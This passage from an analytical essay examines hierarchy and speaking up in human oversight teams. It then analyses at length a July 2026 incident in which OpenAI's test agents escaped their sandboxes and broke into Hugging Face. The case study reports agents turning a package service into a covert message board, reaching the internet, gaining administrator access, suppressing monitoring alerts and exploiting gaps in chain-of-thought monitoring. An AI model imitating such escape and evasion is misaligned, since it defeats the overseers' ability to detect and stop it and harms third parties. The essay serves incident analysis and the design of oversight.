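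| NTSB | First officers may have hesitated, but some may not have noticed the error | Small, since both pilots can see the instruments | Clear on paper, but blurred in the Detroit accident |
| Tost and colleagues | Tested directly, and harmful | Nearly equal for leaders and members | Not tested, since teams decided together |
| Anicich and colleagues | A possible cause of deaths | Not measured | A possible cause of summits, through coordination |
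| Greer and colleagues | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| Klein and colleagues | Juniors led and seniors could step in | Not compared | Observed closely, and apparently helpful |

The evidence that rank harms teams is mostly about whether people speak up, whereas the benefits found relate mostly to who has the right to decide. A team could therefore try to keep the benefit and avoid the harm by naming one person who may pause the agent and requiring that person to hear everyone's view before giving their own. That seems sensible, but no study here compared such a team with the alternatives.

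### Whether knowing a colleague's job makes people speak up

Cross-training might help junior members because people who understand a superior's job can be more confident that they have spotted a mistake. The NTSB mentions that a first officer may struggle to decide whether the captain's decision is wrong. A reviewer who has worked through cases at the specialist's desk would have a better basis for saying that his explanation doesn't account for the credentials file.

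Pilots are a discouraging example, however. Captains and first officers commonly alternate who flies each leg, so they do much of each other's work every week. First officers still didn't challenge captains' errors in most of the accidents. Inexperience explains some of this, but a first officer who knows how to land an aircraft may still lack the standing to tell a captain not to land.

The NTSB wanted airlines to address the problem in training that covers communication and decision-making as well as flying. It asked for special attention to a captain's poor decisions and failures to act. For an oversight team, the equivalent would be to practice saying "I think we should stop" to a specialist who disagrees, which is a different exercise from learning the specialist's job.

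The results of Tost and colleagues suggest that cross-training could be more useful when aimed at the leader. They told the leader that the others had roles and knowledge of their own, which is part of what positional clarification does. An incident lead who spent a shift at the reviewer's desk would learn how much of what the reviewer sees never reaches the summary.

The instruction emphasised that each member had something unique to offer. Cross-training could have the opposite effect if it leaves the lead feeling that he knows everyone's job, because he may then see less reason to ask. He will know what a reviewer does in general, but not what a particular reviewer noticed that night. Trainers could guard against this by ending each exercise with a fact that the lead could have learned only from someone else.

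Cross-training can reduce some differences in what team members know, because people who know what information a colleague lacks can send it. It does not settle decision rights, which require a written rule that people have practised using. A reviewer who understands the specialist's work perfectly may well wait until morning if nobody knows whether she may call the lead at 2 a.m.

### A person in charge of two AI agents

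A software monitor has no career to protect, so fear of a superior doesn't keep it quiet. Unequal information is still a problem, because the person in charge usually sees a condensed version of what the software processed. Narayanan and Feigh, in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, tested whether understanding the AI agents that report to them helps the person in charge.

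Eighty people recruited online each managed two agents while deciding where to place food and a generator in a storm-struck city. Each agent combined maps of flooding and no-go areas into a simplified map and recommended a location. The agents were correct half the time. The managers could accept or override their advice, and received a score after each of 12 rounds.

The experiment had four groups of 20. In two groups, the agents processed the raw maps differently, so their simplified maps could conflict. In the other two, the agents' maps always matched but were wrong in half the rounds. One group of each kind received an explanation of how the agents' maps could differ and what errors resulted.

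| Effect of explaining the agents | When their maps conflicted | When their maps matched |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of decisions | Worse on average | No detectable difference |
| Time per decision | Shorter | Shorter |
| Checking of information sources | Less | Less |
| Agreement with the agents' advice | More | More |

When the agents conflicted, managers who had received no explanation made better decisions on average. They noticed the inconsistency, checked more sources and took longer. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the explanation at first gave the other managers an "illusion of understanding". Similarly, in the cover letter study, people who learned how a writing tool worked let more of its errors through.

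The managers given the explanation reported less effort. Their scores rose by about 1.0 point a round over the 12 rounds, which was a significant increase, while the other managers' scores rose by about 0.6, which wasn't. But each estimate had a margin of 0.4, so the difference in improvement could easily be chance, and it isn't good evidence that the managers given the explanation would eventually have overtaken the others.

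When both agents in a group had the same wrong map, the manager had no correct map to find. An incident lead is in the same position when the reviewer and the specialist settle on one explanation before writing the summary. If each sent the lead their initial account, a conflict between the two accounts would at least prompt the lead to look further.

A person was in charge in all four groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hierarchy works better than a team of equals. The managers also had little at stake, and they had enough information to correct the agents themselves, which a lead may not have. The result is still a good reason to test whether a briefing on the monitor makes a lead more careful or merely quicker.

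Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, reports earlier experiments from the same laboratory in which one person worked with one AI. Giving only one of them a model of the other had both good and bad effects, while giving each a model of the other improved performance. So explaining the monitor to the lead may not be enough, and the monitor may also have to take account of what the lead can't see.

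### Whether the monitor advises, pages or halts

A monitor's designers decide its place in the chain of command. It might post a score in the reviewer's queue, page the incident lead directly, or halt the agent until a person restarts it. The software can be the same in each case, but the choice changes who has to be persuaded and what they have to be persuaded of.

If the monitor only advises, the reviewer, the specialist and the lead all have to take the alert seriously before anyone stops the agent. Any of them can keep the alert from going further by closing it or leaving it out of a summary. If the monitor pages the lead, only the lead has to take it seriously. If the monitor halts the agent, whoever wants the work to continue has to justify restarting it.

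A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each person correctly judges 80 per cent of dangerous alerts and 80 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| What the monitor does | Dangerous alert: agent ends up stopped | Harmless alert: agent ends up running |
|---|---|---|
| Advises, and all three people must agree to stop | 51% | 99% |
| Pages the lead, who may stop the agent | 80% | 80% |
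| Halts, and the lead may restart | 80% | 80% |
| Halts, and two people must separately agree to restart | 96% | 64% |

The first figure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. In the last row, a dangerous agent restarts only if both people are wrong, which happens 4 per cent of the time. The middle two rows have the same percentages, but halting keeps the agent stopped while the lead decides or if the lead misses the call, whereas paging leaves it running.

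Real people's errors are rarely independent. A specialist who has read the reviewer's note is more likely to make the same mistake as the reviewer, so a second approval would add less protection than the table suggests. The lead might also judge an alert less well if no specialist has examined it first.

Halting by default addresses the problem the NTSB found with failures to act. While an agent is running, a reviewer has no obvious moment to object, but once it has halted, somebody has to ask for a restart, and she can mention her doubt then. Rank still matters, because a senior engineer with a deadline may press her to agree. But she can protect the system by withholding her approval, which is easier than persuading her superiors to interrupt the agent.

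The obvious drawback of halting by default is interrupted work. If the monitor halts the agent for each of thirty harmless alerts, and each takes twenty minutes to resolve, the agent loses ten hours. People would soon learn to approve restarts without reading the log, so the halts would no longer lead to real review. It therefore makes more sense to halt for a few serious patterns, such as the use of unexpected credentials after blocked network requests, page the lead for a wider set, and send the rest to the queue.

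The team also needs to decide who may change these settings. If an engineer under pressure can switch the monitor from halting to advising, that engineer has the most important decision-making power in the system.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain regulated products and some uses in areas such as recruitment, education and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also mentions automation bias, which the mammogram readers showed.

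Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Of the three meanings of hierarchy, the two articles cover information and decision rights but include little about voice. An overseer may have the formal authority to press a stop button and still expect her manager to resent her for using it.

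The Act comes closest to dealing with speaking up in its rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people in a crowd from their faces. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks are important because a junior checker who has already heard the senior one's answer may simply repeat it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

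These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A coding agent in a sandbox doesn't obviously belong to either group, so a company that runs one will probably have to decide for itself who may stop it.

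## The missed warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Some of its staff had seen important warning signs before the intrusion, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. These people were overseeing AI, unlike the crews in cockpits and hospitals.

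OpenAI published its account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August 2026. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated how the agents had behaved. The details below about what the staff knew and decided come mostly from OpenAI, which has reasons to present itself well.

### What staff saw, and when

The agents worked in sandboxes, and most were not supposed to communicate with one another or reach the open internet. They could install software through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package service with internet access. Many were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, but an internal-only research model was responsible for most of the intrusion. The agents turned Artifactory into a shared message board and a route to the internet,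 then used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message on the board | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this date, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | |
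| 27 June | Scanned the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found an administrator-level compromise and took the service offline |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
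| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | | OpenAI and Hugging Face matched credentials |

OpenAI doesn't say which team noticed the activity in May, or whom it told. On 26 May, other agents also used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, but anyone who knew about the repository would have had reason to watch for agents using the site again.

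The alert on 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents had gained administrator access the day before, although OpenAI doesn't report that the responders knew this. On 29 June, agents ran their own code inside Artifactory for the first time.

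The responders on 5 July began with a service outage. They discovered the compromise, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had found. About five and a half hours after opening the incident, they had a rebuilt version of Artifactory online. According to OpenAI, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time.

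Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by late afternoon they had a new message board.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company a day later, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. While investigating, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after discovering the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. During the clean-up, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

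### Whether staff understood one another's fields

Four explanations could account for the missed warnings, though no single one fits every date. Staff may not have understood one another's fields. They may have understood but not shared what they knew. Perhaps nobody had a clear rule for stopping the work, or the right to stop it. Or monitoring may not have covered what the agents were doing.

The events of 27 June are evidence against the explanation that people missed the warnings simply because they lacked knowledge. The responders identified the evaluation, the message board and the use of Artifactory as a stepping stone, apparently without help from the people who had trained the models.

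But they could know that the board existed without knowing what it implied. A security engineer might see a port sweep during a test of hacking ability as more or less what the test was meant to produce. Someone who trains models might have worried that the agents were learning to use the board and would look for another after the security team closed the first. OpenAI later found that the agents that rebuilt the board on 8 July came from a model that had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. It thinks training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, and rebuilding Artifactory repaired the software without changing the model.

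OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, that it did not yet understand the implications of the board for containment and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) when it resumed the evaluations. On its running page about the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue". That remark is about the intrusion, not the earlier warnings, so it is only indirect evidence of what staff thought in June.

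A gap between fields may therefore explain why a security fix seemed sufficient on 7 July. If so, the responders might have lacked only a small piece of knowledge, which they could have learned without swapping jobs. An alignment researcher could have told them in one sentence that a habit learned in training can survive a repair to the test environment.

OpenAI's report doesn't cover how the company had trained the responders or whether they had ever worked with alignment researchers, so we can't conclude that a lack of cross-training caused them to miss the warnings. Even people who knew both fields well might have misjudged behaviour that nobody had seen on this scale.

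### What the leaders were not told

The internal team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and the responders had seen it on 27 June. Yet the leaders of the response on 5 July apparently didn't know it existed, which is good evidence that the information wasn't passed on to them.

Someone may have tried to pass the warnings on. The team in May may have reported the board to someone who thought it unimportant. The responders on 27 June may have described it in a ticket that nobody opened eight days later. Or they may have told no one because the run seemed harmless. Each case would need a different remedy, and OpenAI gives too little detail to tell which happened.

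As in the medical cases, the missing information only had to reach someone who could see what it meant. If the responders on 27 June had known about the May observation, they could have seen that the board was not confined to one evaluation, since agents had been using it for at least a month. Leaders who knew about both sightings would have had a reason on 5 July to ask whether the agents would rebuild the board.

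The repair may also have made the pattern harder to see. OpenAI notes that rebuilding Artifactory cleared the message board as a side effect. Responders had preserved the messages in the old storage, but anyone who looked at the new service on 7 July would not have seen them.

Poor communication is a weaker explanation for the advice given on 27 June. The responders had already found the board by then, and the on-call staff still advised against stopping the run. (The people who investigated and the people who gave the advice may not have been the same, and OpenAI's wording leaves this open.)

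### Who could have stopped the evaluations

OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". The phrasing suggests that they treated continuing as the default and looked for something that required them to stop. It is also unclear whether they made the decision or only advised someone who did.

Staff had the authority to stop things on other dates. They took Artifactory offline on the day they found the compromise, and on 19 July they began stopping evaluations about five and a half hours after the alert. But they may have lacked a rule for ambiguous cases, in which agents do something unauthorised that has an innocent-looking explanation. On 27 June, the explanation was that the activity came from an official hacking test.

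In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This suggests that the old rules were unclear, but a company may clarify its rules after an incident even if they didn't contribute to it.

The restart on 7 July may have mattered more than the decision on 27 June. Stopping one run in June would not have removed what the model had learned, and agents in other runs could have kept using the board. The July agents also exploited a separate flaw in Artifactory that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Keeping all cyber evaluations closed would have removed the setting where the intrusion took place, but would have delayed the tests. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or whether anyone argued against it.

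Of the three senses of hierarchy, unequal information fits the record, because responders knew something that leaders didn't. Unclear decision rights may fit it too. It would be a mistake to blame rank, because OpenAI does not report that a junior employee objected and was overruled, or kept quiet for fear of a superior, though it does not rule this out.

### What the monitors covered

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. According to OpenAI, these monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. The company had also left its product safeguards out of these evaluations because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

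This gap best explains the period from 8 to 19 July, when the agents regained internet access, broke into another company and took its data. OpenAI reports no alert of its own during those eleven days.

In July, before the technical report came out, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a total lack of oversight in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* and quoted a claim that OpenAI did not monitor its evaluation systems by default. The report doesn't support quite so strong a claim, because security tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July.

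Better coverage might still have changed what people decided in June. On 26 June, an agent wrote in its chain of thought that an ordinary account seemed to have administrator rights, and that it would try to create its own administrator account. A monitor reading this could have alerted the responders a day later that the compromise was serious. OpenAI discovered the compromise only after Artifactory had failed. It is therefore hard to separate a lack of monitoring from a poor decision, because people decide on the evidence they have.

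### What OpenAI changed in its incident response

In August, OpenAI announced changes to its incident response, some of which it was still developing. The right-hand column matches each change with the explanation it mainly addresses.

| Change | What it requires | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation triggers | Staff must report certain behaviours upward, with a set response for each level of severity | Information that stays with the people who noticed it |
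| Cross-functional teams | The response plan names the security, safety and other teams that must take part | Specialists who don't understand one another's fields |
| Decision rights | The plan settles who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart | No clear right to stop |
| The 30-minute rule | Responders pause the activity unless they can show that a severe alert is false | No clear rule for stopping |
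| Wider monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors read all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Gaps in coverage |

OpenAI's escalation triggers will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. Either trigger would have covered the message board, so the team in May would not have had to judge whether the board was important before reporting it. But OpenAI drew up the list with this incident in mind, and the next failure may involve behaviour that nobody has thought to include.

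Naming the teams that must respond is an alternative to cross-training. OpenAI would call in an alignment researcher to explain what the behaviour means, instead of teaching security engineers about alignment. This relies on transactive memory. It won't help much unless the triggers work, because somebody still has to recognise that the incident needs those people. The researchers also have to say what they think. The physicians who misheard the mannequin's chest had colleagues in the room who could have corrected them.

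OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. So agents could keep working for up to an hour after the monitors first flag them, even if everyone follows the procedure.

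That would still have been much faster than the response on 19 July:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 12:33 | Responders would have had to pause, had the rule applied and the page gone out at once |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens, which they use to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
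| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluations |

Had the alert counted as severe, the rule could have prevented much of the damage inside OpenAI that day. (It could not have helped Hugging Face, because that intrusion was already over.)

It is less clear what the rule would have achieved on 27 June. The responders had traced the port sweep to one of OpenAI's own tests, so they probably knew its cause. If "false positive" means that no outsider is attacking, they could have dismissed the alert and let the run continue, but if it means that no agent is doing anything unauthorised, they would have had to pause, because the message board was unauthorised. OpenAI's description of the rule doesn't settle which meaning applies. Staff would need to agree on one in advance, or someone under pressure to finish a test could choose the more convenient meaning.

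OpenAI is also working on tools that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. It eventually aims for severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. The response would then depend less on one responder's judgement, but the monitor's own errors would do more harm.

### Changes since August

In September, OpenAI introduced a process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) that lets any employee flag misaligned behaviour for investigation and request that the company disclose it publicly. The process would have given the team in May an official way to report its observation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, technical staff decide whether to publish a report, so an employee can't force disclosure.

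In one of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed at the same time, models also used a software repository as a message board. In another, agents working together shared files through a public website, although their task allowed only local files. Publishing such cases may help responders recognise the pattern, which would make a formal trigger less necessary for this behaviour.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how the monitoring had developed by the end of October. It works in layers:

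1. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity.
2. Reviewer models examine its reasoning and its use of tools.
3. Investigative agents can read the full transcript to work out how a sequence of actions fits together, and decide whether a person should step in.

The investigative agents do some of the diagnosis that nobody was assigned to do in the 2 a.m. example. They could also catch a slow build-up that a monitor reading short stretches of the log would miss. But if an agent gives the wrong cause in its summary, the human responder may accept it, as the mammogram readers accepted wrong advice.

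### Whether the new monitoring would have prevented the intrusion

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team before the agents breached Hugging Face. It later replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system. In the replay, according to Business Today, the system alerted the team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

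OpenAI produced these results itself, and it already knew what the monitors had to find. In its August post, OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve how well its monitors detected this kind of behaviour when it reviewed old runs. If the deployed monitors benefited from the same improvements, the replay partly tested them on material OpenAI had used to prepare them. The replay is much weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure.

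The timing also depends on what counts as the escape. According to the timestamps in the technical report, agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, more than 76 hours later. The replay's timing therefore probably starts after the first connection, when an agent broke out of its virtual machine on the night of 9 July. If so, we can't tell from the published figures whether the monitors would have reacted to the first unauthorised connection.

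The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and responders correctly traced its source, but the evaluations continued. OpenAI's claim is about when someone would have been alerted, but preventing the intrusion would also have required that person to stop the run.

A real incident in September is somewhat better evidence, since nobody could tune the monitors to it beforehand. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI says that its system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. This is one incident, reported by the company, but the response was a great improvement on the eleven days in July.

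Agents may also interfere with the monitors. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites the state's lawsuit as saying that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Most of the new response process begins with an alert, so a suppressed alert would not trigger the 30-minute rule or the paging system. An employee who notices something odd could still report it.

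### Criticism and investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. No court has yet tested these allegations. Ignoring a sign is also different from missing it. The internal team in May and the responders in June noticed the board, but whether anyone ignored it depends on what they thought it meant.

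CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. This suggests another possible explanation, that staff understood the warning, shared it and had the authority to stop, but judged the tests too valuable to interrupt. The quick restart in July is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with responders sincerely believing they had fixed the problem.

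OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also rejected the state's description but called the incident a complete mistake, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He said he learned how serious it was from a security team member who wrote that they had never seen anything like it in their career. OpenAI then moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work.

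The complaint and OpenAI's account differ on how the company found out. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. The technical report suggests a mixture of the two. OpenAI had known about an attack on Hugging Face since 17 July at the latest, its own alert on 19 July led it to its agents, and the two companies needed information from both sides to establish that they were investigating the same incident.

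Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to how people describe the incident. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, they argue that investigations focused on the models' behaviour could build the company's defence for it. They want investigators to examine the design of the test environment and management's decisions. This is useful when an account begins with on-call staff, because long before 27 June somebody had decided to run hacking tests without chain-of-thought monitoring and to give many agents the same Artifactory credentials.

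OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it says that they "should have". In the post, it also acknowledges that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. That omission is the main obstacle to choosing between the explanations. The on-call staff may have thought that the board was harmless, that someone else was dealing with it, or that they had no right to interrupt an important test, and each belief would have led to the same advice. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating, and any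 of them could ask for the staff's messages from 27 June and the approval for the restart on 7 July.
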